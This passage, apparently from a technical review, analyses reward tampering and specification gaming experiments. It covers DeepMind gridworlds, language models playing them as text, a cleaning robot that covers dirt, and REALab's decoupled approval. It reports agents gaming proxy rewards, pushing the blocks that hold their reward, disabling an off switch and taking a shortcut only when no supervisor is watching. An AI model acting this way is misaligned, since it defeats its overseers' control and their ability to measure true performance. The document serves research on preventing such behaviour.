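The results for a single goal tile do not match the expected behaviour. All three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so each leaves the same two candidates, the goal and the corrupt tile. The agent should pick the goal about half the time and average a true reward of about 0.45. The values for $\delta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.8$ correspond to picking it about 15 times and 5 times in 100, far too few to be chance. The observed reward of 0.838 for $\delta = 0.2$ is also unexpectedly low, because both candidates give at least 0.9. The discussion of the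 experiment does not explain these figures, so the differences between thresholds in that column are weak evidence.

Everitt and colleagues also prove a guarantee for quantilising agents. If at most $q$ of $|S|$ states are corrupt, the best threshold limits the average true reward the agent misses per step to

$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

With one corrupt state in a thousand, this is about 0.06, and with one in 25 it is 0.36. But the proof assumes that high-reward states are common, and in the test grid at least 20 of the 25 tiles give a reward of only 0.1. The guarantee therefore does not cover the experiment, and with one goal tile the agents fell short by more than 0.36 at every threshold.

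### Whisky, gold and the learner's own exploration rate

The bucket and the corrupt tile affect the reward that reaches the learner, but another of the 2017 gridworlds lets the agent alter its own decision-making. In the whisky-and-gold world of Leike and colleagues, a gold coin is worth 50 and ends the episode, and every step subtracts 1. A flask of whisky next to the starting square is worth 5, but drinking it raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9 for the rest of the episode. This tests whether a learner without a self-model can deal with an action that changes the learner. It is not a case of reward tampering, because observed and true reward are the same here.

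In the layout that Leike and colleagues released, the direct route to the gold passes over the whisky and takes four moves, for a return of 51 if nothing goes wrong. The route around the whisky takes six moves and returns 44. After the agent drinks, each move has a 90% chance of being random. A random move matches the one it chose a quarter of the time, so the agent makes its chosen move only 32.5% of the time. If it keeps aiming for the gold, it needs about 30 more steps on average, and its return is only a little over 20.

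One-step Q-learning overestimates the value of drinking the whisky. After the drink, the best actions still lead straight to the gold in three moves, so the estimate for drinking approaches 51. The agent may stumble around the grid hundreds of times without correcting the estimate, because each update assumes that it will act perfectly from the next square onwards. The estimate would be correct if the agent followed the best policy, but after drinking it rarely can.

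Sarsa learns from the moves the agent actually makes, so the wasted steps lower the value of the squares where they occur and, in turn, the value of moving onto the whisky. Leike and colleagues ran Rainbow with both the Q-learning and Sarsa rules, using an exploration rate of 0.2 before the first drink. The agent drank the whisky under Q-learning but learned to walk around it under Sarsa. They left out A2C because it has no epsilon, the exploration rate that the whisky raises.

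The researchers had to use one-step updates to get this contrast. They note that Rainbow quickly learns to avoid the whisky if its updates span three steps. A three-step update uses the rewards the agent actually received over those steps, which reflect part of the loss from stumbling, before adding a best-case estimate of later rewards.

In this gridworld, the Sarsa learner can avoid the whisky without a self-model to predict that drinking would make it clumsy. It only needs a lower value for the move that leads to the drink. The designers helped by making the change in exploration rate visible in the observation, so the learner can keep separate values for the same square before and after drinking without knowing what the signal means.

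The agent can learn from experience here, without a self-model, because its mistakes are frequent and their effects are temporary. The flask is one move from the start, so at an exploration rate of 0.2 the agent drinks by accident on about 5% of its first moves, even after it has learned to avoid the flask. Each drink spoils only one episode, because the exploration rate resets before the next. If a single drink had damaged the learner permanently, it could not have learned by comparing episodes with and without a drink.

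On-policy learning doesn't always lead to the behaviour designers want. In the suite's off-switch world, a tile on the way to the goal stops the agent half the time, and a button off the direct path disables the interruption. A2C, which learns on-policy, learned to press the button. Taking its own failures into account leads a learner to avoid the whisky, but also to disable its off switch. Rainbow, which learns off-policy, was indifferent to interruptions, as the designers wanted, although they had to make sure that it learned from the action the interruption forced on it.

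### Whether the test is fair

A sceptic could say that these experiments prove little, because the designers put the tampering cell in the grid themselves and the agent cannot know that using it is wrong. Leike and colleagues raise the second point in their paper. As far as the agent can tell, the bucket might be a clever solution, such as a sprinkler that waters every plant at once.

They reply that they made the reward and the hidden score differ on purpose, because designers of real systems will also write imperfect reward functions and the worlds show what the resulting failures look like. They want agents to follow an objective "not to the letter, but rather in spirit", and they argue that agents can do this if they have more information than a reward for the current state. For example, an agent could learn how good a state is while it is in a different state, where its sensors work.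 The tomato agent would then have other evidence to compare with what it sees with a bucket on its head.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if designers can rule out no pattern of corruption, any agent that has only its observed reward to go on has a worst-case loss at least half that of the worst possible agent. For any world in which rewards lie between 0 and 1, there is a second world in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1 - r$ and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. Over $t$ steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to $t$, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. The robot in the shower could switch to baking cakes, for example, but it has no evidence that the reward for cakes is genuine.

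So the sceptic is right that the agent cannot know better, but this does not weaken the experiments as evidence of accidental tampering, because a learner that tampers by trial and error does not know what the reward was for.

The complaint about placement is more damaging. The gridworlds are a good test of whether a learner will repeat tampering it first did by accident, but they almost guarantee that the accident happens. A random walker reaches the bucket about once an episode, and the misreporting tile is one of only 25. If putting on the bucket had required five particular actions in the right order, a learner that already had a good watering route might have trained for the full million steps without ever doing it.

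### The same worlds for language models

All these learners began with no knowledge of the grid. Çağatan and Zhao turned the gridworlds into text and gave them to four language models from 2025: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, and the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-235B. The prompts contained the grid drawn in characters, the model's own symbol, the four possible moves and the model's last few steps. They did not state the task, and the published prompt templates include no rewards. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps in every world, without training on any of them.

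In the tomato world, GPT-5-mini had an average observed score of 13.26 and a true score of 3.41. If the rewards match the released code, the observed score is the average number of cells that look watered over 50 steps, and the true score is the average number of plants that are actually watered. On that reading, GPT-5-mini kept an average of 3.4 of the 13 plants watered. Eight are watered at the start, so an agent that never watered any would average 2.8. The gap between the scores corresponds to about 20 of the 50 steps in the bucket. The gap was smaller for GPT-4.1-mini (10.72 against 3.64) and Qwen3 Thinking (7.78 against 3.78). Qwen3 Instruct scored 5.01 on both measures, so it stayed out of the bucket, but it did not water much.

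The behaviour appeared at once, and Çağatan and Zhao present it as specification gaming that appears without training, but a model that sees no rewards can hardly have been pursuing them. The bucket is a letter O at the end of a short recess, and a model could easily mistake it for a destination. Çağatan and Zhao found a similar mistake in the off-switch world, where Qwen3 Thinking scored well because it took the interruption tile, a letter I, for an item to collect and walked straight into it. The tomato result is therefore better evidence that prior knowledge can lead a model to a tampering cell than that the model was seeking what the cell provides.

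The whisky results do not test what the original did. Çağatan and Zhao report that all four models nearly solved this world, with GPT-5-mini averaging 47.87. An agent that avoids the whisky can get at most 44, so GPT-5-mini must have drunk it in about half of its episodes. Its average would have been far lower if drinking had made its moves random. In the code that Leike and colleagues released, the agent's own program has to add the random moves. The text version apparently did not add them, so the whisky was a harmless bonus on the way to the gold.

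### Reinforcement learning from a knowledgeable start

Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train smaller models, versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their policy-gradient method, GRPO, runs several attempts from the same starting point and makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. The four worlds they trained on did not include the tomato or whisky world, so their results concern other ways of exploiting a reward and apply to tampering only by analogy.

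One of the four is the absent-supervisor world, where a shortcut to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and only then does the observed score include a 30-point penalty for stepping on the tile. The true score always includes it. In the released layout, the shortcut gives an observed score of 47 without a supervisor and 17 with one, and the long way round gives 41. After training, two of the three runs of the 7-billion-parameter model had an observed score of about 25 and a true score of about 10. An agent that took the shortcut every time, with some wasted moves, would get roughly the same scores. Çağatan and Zhao explain that the models settle on the shortcut because they can read the grid and head straight for the goal. They never try the safe route, so GRPO has no good attempt to reinforce.

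This kind of lock-in also lowers observed reward. An agent that always takes the shortcut averages 32, while one that takes the long way whenever the supervisor is watching averages 44. An agent exploring at random in such a small grid would probably find the better policy eventually.

The explanation fits the 14-billion-parameter model less well. Its observed score reached about 40 and its true score about 25. An agent that always took the shortcut could not average 40, so this model must have taken the longer, safe route in many supervised episodes. It seems to have learned that route and used it mainly when the supervisor was present.

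In the boat race, the trained models stepped back and forth on one arrow tile. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached an observed score of about 22 but a true score near zero. Çağatan and Zhao again attribute this to a lack of exploration, because the models never sampled a complete lap. But laps earn no extra observed reward, so training would not have favored laps even if the models had sampled them.

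Several changes to the training failed to help. Crediting individual steps instead of whole attempts made no difference in the absent-supervisor world. A prompt that encouraged exploration produced more varied behaviour for a while, but the model settled on the shortcut once it found it. A longer record of past moves didn't help either. A small bonus for varied output had no effect on the exploits, and a bonus ten times as large made the output incoherent. The bonus encourages variety in individual words, but finding a different route takes a series of unusual moves.

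Prior knowledge affects how likely a learner is to tamper by accident. A learner with no prior knowledge starts with random moves, while a language model starts mostly with moves that look sensible. The model may walk to a marked cell in its first episode, even if a random explorer would take thousands of episodes to reach it, and training can then reinforce going there if the cell gives reward. But a language model could take far longer than a random explorer to find a sequence of moves that looks pointless, unless it understands how the reward works and can see what the moves would achieve.

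## A cleaning robot that covers dirt it was meant to remove

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined an office robot that earns reward when it sees no messes. The robot might clean, but it might also close its eyes or cover the messes with something opaque. The designers want a clean office, but the reward can depend only on what imperfect sensors detect. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built and trained a small version of this robot. A rug in this gridworld hides one patch of dirt at a time, whereas the bucket in the tomato world hides every dry plant at once.

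### The grid and its sensor

Of the grid's 25 cells, four have dirt, one has a disposal bin and 20 have bare floor. The agent can move in four directions, vacuum or cover. Covering puts a rug over the dirt in the agent's cell. Vacuuming picks up the dirt, or deposits it if the agent is on the bin. The agent can carry only one unit of dirt at a time, and an episode lasts 40 steps.

The sensor counts the cells that are empty or covered, so its reading starts at 20 and can't exceed 24. The agent's basic reward at each step is the change in this reading. The true reward, which the agent never receives, is 1 for each unit of dirt it puts in the bin.

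Covering a patch of dirt raises the sensor's reading by 1, and so does picking the dirt up, because the cell is then empty. Depositing the dirt in the bin doesn't change the reading, so the agent gains from walking there only because it has to empty its load before it can pick up the next unit.

Before training anything, Osei wrote two fixed policies and ran each on 20 random layouts. The "exploiter", which covers any dirt it stands on, finished with an average sensor reading of 24.0 and a true reward of 0. The honest policy, which takes dirt to the bin, finished with an average sensor reading of 23.9 and a true reward of 3.6. It evidently picked up 3.9 units of dirt on average and was sometimes still carrying a unit when time ran out.

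*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a proxy reward hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. These two policies meet that test, but the final reading favors concealment by only a tenth of a point, so it gives an agent almost no reason to prefer it. If a trained agent conceals dirt anyway, one possible reason is that covering is much easier to discover by trial and error.

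### What the trained agent did

Osei trained a deep Q-network with two hidden layers of 128 units for 500 episodes on one fixed layout. Its exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.05 over the first 300 episodes. The true reward stayed close to zero throughout. In a final run without exploration, the agent reached a sensor reading of 23 and a true reward of 0, with two covers and no deliveries.

These numbers don't quite agree. A rise from 20 to 23 means that the agent dealt with three patches, but it covered only two. It must have picked up the third and never delivered it, which would fit Osei's remark that the agent found two ways to exploit the sensor. However, Osei later gives the total rise in this run as 2. A second agent, trained with a penalty, started from the same grid and also finished at 23, and Osei gives its rise as 3. Either the first agent's final reading or its total rise must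 therefore be wrong. The true reward is zero in both cases, so the error doesn't affect the main result.

### Easier to find, or quicker to pay

Osei argues that an agent exploring at random will easily find concealment, which takes one action, but is unlikely to find the whole honest route before exploration fades. When standing on dirt, such an agent has a one in six chance of covering it and the same chance of vacuuming it up. But if the bin is three moves away, the chance that it then goes straight there and deposits the dirt is at most 3 in 1,296, and even then it gets no sensor reward until it picks up another unit.

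An experiment with language models supports the idea that agents learn first what they happen to do most. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used GRPO to train a small model on maths problems, with another model judging its answers. Some judges accept empty answers, such as a single opening brace, as correct. Before the GRPO training, the researchers made the small model produce several kinds of empty answer by mixing them into its training data. For each kind, they multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, it first exploited the kind with the highest product. The kind the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs.

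Osei's agent earns the same reward from the sensor for covering a patch of dirt as for picking one up, so this rule would favour whichever the agent manages more often. But an agent may not keep a strategy it finds early. In three further runs by Lyu and colleagues, the model switched from the kind of answer it had first exploited to one that the judge accepted more reliably.

Covering also brings reward sooner, which matters because Osei's discount factor is 0.95. Suppose every trip between two patches, or between a patch and the bin, takes three moves. The exploiter covers its four patches on steps 4, 8, 12 and 16. The honest agent has to visit the bin between patches, so it receives its four units of reward on steps 4, 12, 20 and 28. Without discounting, both earn 4. With discounting, the exploiter's rewards are worth 2.59 at the start of the episode and the honest agent's are worth 2.05,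 so an agent that knew both routes perfectly would still choose to cover.

The hand-coded policies nearly tie in their final readings, but not in the discounted reward that the Q-network learns to maximise. Ease of discovery may well explain what the agent learned, but the experiment can't separate it from the effect of discounting. Training without discounting would help, since episodes are only 40 steps long and the two policies would then receive nearly the same reward. If the agent still covered the dirt, ease of discovery would be the better explanation.

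### Help with a sparse reward

Osei reports that epsilon-greedy exploration alone gave the agent too little signal to discover either route in a practical amount of training, because only four of the 25 cells affect reward. So Osei added reward shaping, which gives small extra rewards for progress. If the agent needed this shaping, then sparse reward can make even a one-action exploit hard to find.

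The evidence for this claim is weaker than it sounds, because Osei gives no results for an agent without shaping. The claim is also a little surprising, because an agent moving at random would at first earn a reward on about one step in 20, or once or twice an episode. It would spend about 16% of its steps on the four dirty cells, and a third of its actions there would cover dirt or pick it up. The agent may have learned too slowly from these rewards, but it would almost certainly have come across them.

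*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) gives clearer evidence from a simulated robot arm that had to stack one brick on another. When rewarded only for a finished stack, the arm failed to learn. An extra reward for grasping the first brick taught it to grasp, but very slowly. Another for reaching the brick sped this up, but the arm still never learned to stack. It succeeded only once the researchers added rewards that grew smoothly as the hand approached the brick and the brick approached its target.

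Shaping can also create an exploit. One of the agents flipped the brick over instead of lifting it. Krakovna explained in *Specification gaming* that the agent earned a fixed shaping reward whenever the brick's bottom face was more than 3 cm up, and flipping was an easy way to get it. As with the rug, the agent took the easier of two routes to the same reward, since stacking the brick upside down would have taken more effort.

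Osei used a kind of shaping designed to avoid changing which behaviour is best. It adds

$$F = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

to the reward, where the potential $\phi$ is minus the distance to the agent's next objective. If the agent is carrying nothing, that is the distance to the nearest dirt. If it is carrying dirt, it is the distance to the bin and on to the nearest remaining dirt. Each potential that the agent gains on one step is subtracted on the next, so over a whole episode the additions almost cancel.

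Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the guarantee holds only if the potential is zero when an episode ends, even when time runs out. Osei doesn't mention this condition. At Osei's shaping scale of 0.2, an agent that finishes away from its objective would lose about 0.026 of discounted return per cell of distance, so the effect is probably small.

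Shaping can change what an agent learns first, even if it doesn't change the best policy. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) predicts that shaping will increase deaths in lava early in training on a navigation task, although dying is never the best choice. Osei's shaping should bias early learning towards using the rug. An agent standing on dirt has a potential of 0. If it covers the dirt and the next patch is three cells away, it gets 1 from the sensor and loses 0.57 in shaping, for a net reward of 0.43. If it picks the dirt up and faces a six-cell trip to the bin and on to the next patch, it loses 1.14 instead, for a net reward of −0.14.

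The agent recovers both losses as it walks towards the next objective. But with estimates that start near zero, its first updates would raise the value of covering and lower the value of picking up. This effect, which Osei doesn't discuss, is a third possible reason why the agent learned to cover. It would also work against the purpose of the shaping, which was to help the agent find both routes.

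### Paying the agent not to cover

Osei then trained another agent for 800 episodes, with a penalty of 2 each time it covered dirt or ended an episode with dirt in hand. In its final run, this agent never covered dirt. It reached a sensor reading of 23 and a true reward of 2 out of a possible 4.

Osei proves that the rise in the sensor reading equals the number of deliveries plus the number of covers, plus one if the agent is still carrying dirt at the end. Before shaping and discounting, the penalised agent's total reward is therefore its deliveries minus these deductions. The agent never receives the true reward directly, but subtracting the penalty from the sensor reward gives it the same information. Using such a penalty on a real robot would require a sensor that detects every cover, and a robot with that sensor would not have counted dirt under the rug as removed.

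Besides the penalty, this agent had 300 more episodes of training and learned from demonstrations. Osei recorded 20 episodes of an honest policy and drew half of every training batch from them. Hester, Vecerik and Pietquin (2017) found in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* that even small sets of demonstrations greatly speed up learning. Similar help made shaping unnecessary in the brick-stacking experiment, where the arm learned the full task from the sparse reward once its episodes began at points along a successful run.

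Osei reports that in an earlier version, the demonstrations were stored in the same memory as the agent's ordinary experience, which eventually overwrote them. The true reward then fell back towards the first agent's level, which suggests that the demonstrations mattered a great deal. So the penalty can discourage covering, but the agent seems to have needed regular reminders of how to deliver. Osei did not test the penalty without demonstrations, or demonstrations without the penalty. Testing demonstrations alone would also show whether an agent that has often been shown how to deliver still prefers to cover.

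There is another problem with the second agent's totals. Osei reports a rise of 3, two deliveries and a cost of 1. Since the agent covered nothing, it must have ended the episode still holding a unit of dirt. Yet Osei describes its policy as free of abandonment and attributes the missing deliveries to the agent moving back and forth near the edges of the grid.

Discounting may have weakened this part of the penalty. The agent loses 2 immediately for a cover, but it is penalized for undelivered dirt only at the last step. Fourteen steps earlier, that penalty is discounted to 0.98, less than the 1 the agent gains by picking the dirt up. The agent also can't tell when the last step is coming, because its observation contains no clock.

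Osei reports only one final run for each agent, on a single layout, so chance could make a large difference to the results. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs in which language models learned to code in environments with known loopholes. Even with identical settings, some runs took longer than others to reach the point where at least half of the model's attempts exploited a loophole. A model that exploited loopholes more often at the start did not necessarily reach that point sooner. How often an agent stumbles on an exploit may help predict which one it learns first, but it does not reliably predict when the exploit will become common.

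### Tampering with the sensor or gaming the reward

If the sensor is a camera, covering dirt looks like input tampering. A rug hides one cell from the camera, much as a picture in front of the lens would hide the whole scene. Everitt and colleagues discuss the picture example.

They also note that an agent has some reason not to spoil observations it needs. The cleaning agent has no such reason, because its own observation distinguishes a covered cell from a clean one, even though the sensor gives the same reading for both.

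The code, however, has no camera. The reward function has access to the state of every cell, and Osei wrote it to count covered cells as clean. Described this way, the agent is gaming a badly written reward function, and deleting one word from the rule would stop it. Input tampering is still the better name for what the experiment is meant to represent, because the designers of a real robot could not make a camera see through a rug by rewriting the reward. Picking up dirt and never delivering it is reward gaming under either description, because the sensor correctly registers the floor as clean.

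## Movable blocks that hold the reward: DeepMind's REALab

DeepMind's REALab is a three-dimensional simulated world where the reward is stored in objects that the agent can push around. Osei's cleaning robot, by contrast, had no physical sensor within its reach. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the platform, and *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments that compare several kinds of learner on it.

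Most simulators deliver the reward through a channel that no action can affect. In REALab, a feedback function computes a number as usual, but the platform then writes that number into a "register" inside the simulated room, and the learner receives whatever the register shows. Leike and colleagues had listed the machine register that holds the reward signal among the places where an agent might interfere, and REALab makes that register an object the agent can bump into. Disturbing the register does not change the reward function or its inputs, so this is reward tampering but not input tampering.

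### Two blocks and a distance

Each register in the experiments consists of a base block and an offset block, and the distance between them encodes the number. If the agent moves the offset block, it corrupts only the next reading, but moving the base block corrupts every later reading. This would follow if the platform writes each number by placing the offset block at the right distance from the base block's original position. Each write would then correct a displaced offset block but leave a displaced base block where it is.

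Suppose each unit of distance represents one point of reward, and the agent has 200 steps left. Pushing the offset block 5 units too far adds 5 points once. Pushing the base block 5 units in the other direction adds 5 points on every remaining step, for a total of 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, that total is worth about 433 points at the time of the push. A push that brings the blocks closer together would lower the reading, so an early accident can also teach the agent to avoid the blocks.

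Uesato and colleagues describe the set-up mathematically as a corrupt feedback MDP. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard description of a problem by its states, actions, transitions and rewards.) At each step the agent is in state $s$, sends a query $k$ and takes an action that leads to state $s'$. The true feedback on the query is $\delta(s,k)$. For most of their theory, they assume that the agent observes

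$$\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$$

where $c_{s'}$ is the corruption in the new state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the query is simply the action the agent takes, and the feedback is its reward. The assumption is that corruption may depend on what the agent did, but adds the same amount whatever the query was about.

### Apples behind a locked door

In the main task, Unlock Door, the agent controls an avatar, sees the room from the avatar's viewpoint and has a fixed time to collect apples. Small apples in a large room are worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 points is behind a door, which the avatar unlocks by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

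Because of that last rule, tampering gives the agent a reason not to finish the task. An agent that has moved the base block in its favour receives extra observed reward for as long as the episode lasts, so it would lose reward by taking the large apple.

The researchers measured tampering by comparing the number the feedback function produced with the number the agent read. The two match, apart from small errors in the physics simulation, unless something disturbs the blocks. An episode counted as tampering if the gap ever exceeded 10, the value of the large apple, so light knocks did not count. However, the measure does not distinguish a clumsy collision from a deliberate-looking throw, or one large disturbance from fifty.

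### What the agents did

Uesato and colleagues based their Q-learning agents on R2D2, which learns from replayed experience and uses a recurrent neural network to retain information from earlier observations. They based their policy-gradient agents on PPO, which Burda and colleagues also used. Each agent collected experience with 80 copies of itself for 8 hours, or roughly 100 million steps in total, except the standard agent, which trained for 24 hours. The researchers then fixed each policy and measured its behaviour over 5,000 episodes. They generally averaged results over two random seeds, but for the standard agent they report the spread over three.

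The standard agent learned from discounted reward as it appeared in the blocks. For comparison, an agent with secure reward received it directly, although the blocks were still in the room. The other agents in the table learned from approval, a score for how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. Because the score already covers the future, these agents were fully myopic, with a discount factor of 0. In a real application, a person might supply the approval. Here it was calculated with the value network of the agent with secure reward, by taking an action's estimated value and subtracting the average over all actions in that state. The approval scores did not account for tampering.

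| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent with secure reward scored about as much as expected from collecting the large apple and five small ones. The standard agent collected the equivalent of one small apple per episode. It cannot have done the task properly even in the 22% of episodes without tampering, because an average of 14.8 in those episodes alone would have raised its overall mean above 3. In those episodes, it may have been trying to reach the blocks, or may have moved them too little to pass the threshold.

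This is a stronger demonstration than the bucket in the tomato world. The standard agent had no model to predict what moving a block would do, and it had to learn from a first-person view which objects mattered. Uesato and colleagues believe theirs was the first empirical study of tampering incentives with neural-network policies. The agents in the 2017 tomato world also used neural networks, though its designers classified that world as an example of reward gaming.

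The agent with secure reward gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate roughly measures how often a competent agent disturbs them by accident in this room. The policy-gradient agent with decoupled approval had the same rate. For most agents, tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between seeds, and mean returns varied by less than 1. The standard agent's tampering rate varied by 20 points. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, because its returns were roughly 300 times as large as those in the set-up with secure reward.

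Adding a learned tampering detector to the standard agent's training did not stop it from tampering.

### Why a short-sighted agent tampers only in passing

The approval agents without decoupling tampered far less than the standard agent, even though they read their feedback from the same kind of blocks. The reason is in what they maximise. With a discount factor of 0, such an agent learns to choose

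$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \Big( \delta(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[c_{s'} \mid s,a\big] \Big)$$

The second term is the corruption the agent can expect in the next state. If the avatar is across the room from the blocks, no single action can move them, so the term is the same for every action and the approval scores determine which action the agent chooses. If the avatar is beside a block, one action may change the term a lot.

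Suppose that walking towards an apple has an approval score of 0.5, and that turning towards a block and pushing it each score −0.3. The push also adds 20 to the reading, for a total of 19.7, so an agent beside the block pushes it. One move earlier, the agent compares −0.3 for turning towards the block with 0.5 for walking towards the apple, and walks towards the apple. A learner with a higher discount factor would pass the value of the push back to the turn and to the steps before it, but a fully myopic learner multiplies that part of the update by zero.

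Accordingly, an approval agent collected apples until its route brought it close to a register, threw the register, and then returned to the apples. The formula also explains why it returned. If the base block stays out of place, it adds the same amount to every later reading, whatever the agent does next, so the actions are again ranked by approval.

A myopic agent may therefore hardly ever tamper if the blocks lie away from the best route. In a second task, Seek-Avoid, the agent had to gather some objects and avoid others. The standard agent tampered in 68% of episodes and had a mean return of 1.6. Both approval agents without decoupling tampered in only 1%, with returns of 10.0 and 14.4. This result does not isolate the effect of myopia, because the researchers had trained the agent that supplied the approval to avoid tampering. When they used approval that did not take tampering into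 account, both the agent that supplied it and the agents that learned from it tampered often.

Myopia also protects less when a single action can cover many steps. Uesato and colleagues point out that agents trained on approval in the real world would probably choose high-level actions, such as an instruction that a separate controller carries out through many small movements. One such instruction could include both walking to the block and pushing it.

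### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

Decoupled approval removes the remaining reason to tamper by breaking the link between an action and the feedback it corrupts. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one of them, $a$, and asks for approval of the other, $k$. The policy-gradient version then applies

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

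The update changes the probability of the action the agent asked about, but any corruption in $\tilde d$ comes from the action it carried out. For example, if the agent throws a block while asking about walking to an apple, the update reinforces walking to the apple.

The two actions will sometimes coincide, so the agent will sometimes reinforce a push that has just inflated its own score. Over many updates, this does not favour pushing. Because $a$ and $k$ are independent, the average contribution of the corruption to the update is

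$$\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = 0$$

The last sum is always 1 because the agent must choose some action, and the gradient of a constant is zero. So on average the agent learns exactly what it would have from uncorrupted approval.

Uesato and colleagues give an example with two actions. The good action has a true approval of 1 and the tampering action has 0, but taking the tampering action adds 10 to the reading. An ordinary approval learner receives 1 for the good action and 10 for tampering. Suppose a decoupled learner currently takes each action half the time. Whichever action it queries, the reading includes the extra 10 half the time, so the averages are 6 for the good action and 5 for tampering.

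The readings are very noisy. Each one is either 1 or 11 for the good action and either 0 or 10 for tampering, so the learner would need something like 200 readings of each to detect the difference of 1 between their averages with reasonable confidence. Decoupling protects the average update, but an unlucky run early in training can still push the learner toward tampering.

Asking a supervisor about every action before the agent carries it out could have a similar effect, because the feedback would arrive before any tampering. But the agent would have to wait for an answer at every step. With decoupling, the supervisor can answer later, though it is harder to judge an action the agent never took.

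Q-learning needs an extra correction because the agent's preferences change during training. Suppose that in the two-action example, an epsilon-greedy agent takes its preferred action 95% of the time, and 95% of its queries are about that action. While it prefers tampering, readings average 9.5 for tampering and 10.5 for the good action. While it prefers the good action, they average 0.5 and 1.5. The good action averages 1 higher in both periods. But if the periods are equally long, the average over all queries is 9.05 for tampering and 1.95 for the good action, because most queries about tampering come from the period when the agent prefers tampering.

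The correction makes each update larger in proportion to how unlikely the query was, so rare queries count as much overall as common ones. In the example, this restores the averages of 6 and 5. Uesato and colleagues ran the two-action world 100 times for each method, with random starting values. With the correction, 98% of runs favoured the good action more than 80% of the time, compared with 15% without it and none with ordinary approval Q-learning. In Unlock Door, leaving out the correction raised tampering from 12% to 19%.

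The 12% rate is still twice that of the agent with secure reward. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the correction may work less well with a neural network than with a table. Rohin Shah, who summarised the work in the *Alignment Newsletter*, thought the difference could be noise. The gap of 6 percentage points is larger than the usual variation between seeds, but with only two seeds either explanation is possible.

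The researchers also generated 1,000 small random worlds with ten states and four actions each, and made the corruption larger than the rewards. They counted a run as a success if the learner obtained at least 80% as much true return as the agent that supplied its approval. The policy-gradient learner succeeded in all 1,000 worlds with decoupling and in 35% of them without it.

These worlds satisfy the assumption that corruption does not depend on the query. Uesato and colleagues consider it too strong for many real settings, where an action could raise the scores only of queries about itself. For example, a message might persuade a supervisor to approve of similar messages. They acknowledge that the assumption does not strictly hold in REALab either. This may be because the agent's query also passes through a register, which the avatar could disturb. Decoupling still worked well there.

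### Two meanings of incentive

Moving a block by accident is harmless in the long run if training does not reinforce it. Uesato and colleagues describe this using two kinds of incentive, both properties of the learning algorithm.

An algorithm has a convergence incentive for a policy if training converges to that policy with probability 1. The incentive is aligned if the policy chooses the actions with the highest true approval in every state.

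An update incentive concerns the direction of each step. Let $\bar R(\theta)$ be the average true approval, in a given state, of the actions that a policy with parameters $\theta$ would choose. Update incentives are aligned if, in every state and at every point in training,

$$\bar R(\bar\theta_{t+1}) \ge \bar R(\theta_t)$$

where $\bar\theta_{t+1}$ stands for the parameters after an average update. In other words, the expected update never makes the policy worse by the standard of true approval.

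Uesato and colleagues prove that decoupled Q-learning with a table of values has an aligned convergence incentive, meaning that the difference between the learned values of any two actions approaches the difference between their true approvals. They also prove that the policy-gradient version has an aligned update incentive when the policy is a mixture of two fixed behaviours. They have no proof of convergence for neural networks, so the results in Unlock Door are evidence separate from these proofs.

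Convergence incentives do not account for exploration, so a standard learner's convergence incentive can favour tampering even if the learner never comes near a block in practice. Update incentives describe how a learner changes after it tampers by chance. The standard learner becomes more likely to repeat a profitable push, while the decoupled learner on average does not.

### When the blocks lay too far away

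Kumar and colleagues found that agents did not discover tampering when the registers were too far away, so they tuned the distance. The 78% in Unlock Door therefore comes from an environment they had adjusted to make discovery possible.

The distance to the block is unlikely to explain the agents' failure. Suppose that moving the base block adds 10 points per step for the rest of a very long episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, this is worth about 1,000 points to an agent beside the block and about 134 to one 200 steps away. Even 134 is about nine times the 14.8 points that a good agent earns from apples, so a standard agent that knew what the block did would have gone to it. Without that knowledge, the agents had no reason to go, and their random moves did not take them there.

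Distance can have this effect quite abruptly. The time a random walker needs to get a given distance from its start grows roughly with the square of that distance. If the walker usually reaches a block 20 steps away within 400 steps, it needs about 10,000 to reach one 100 steps away. It also has to start over whenever an episode ends. Meanwhile, the agent is learning to collect apples, and it makes fewer detours as its route becomes more regular.

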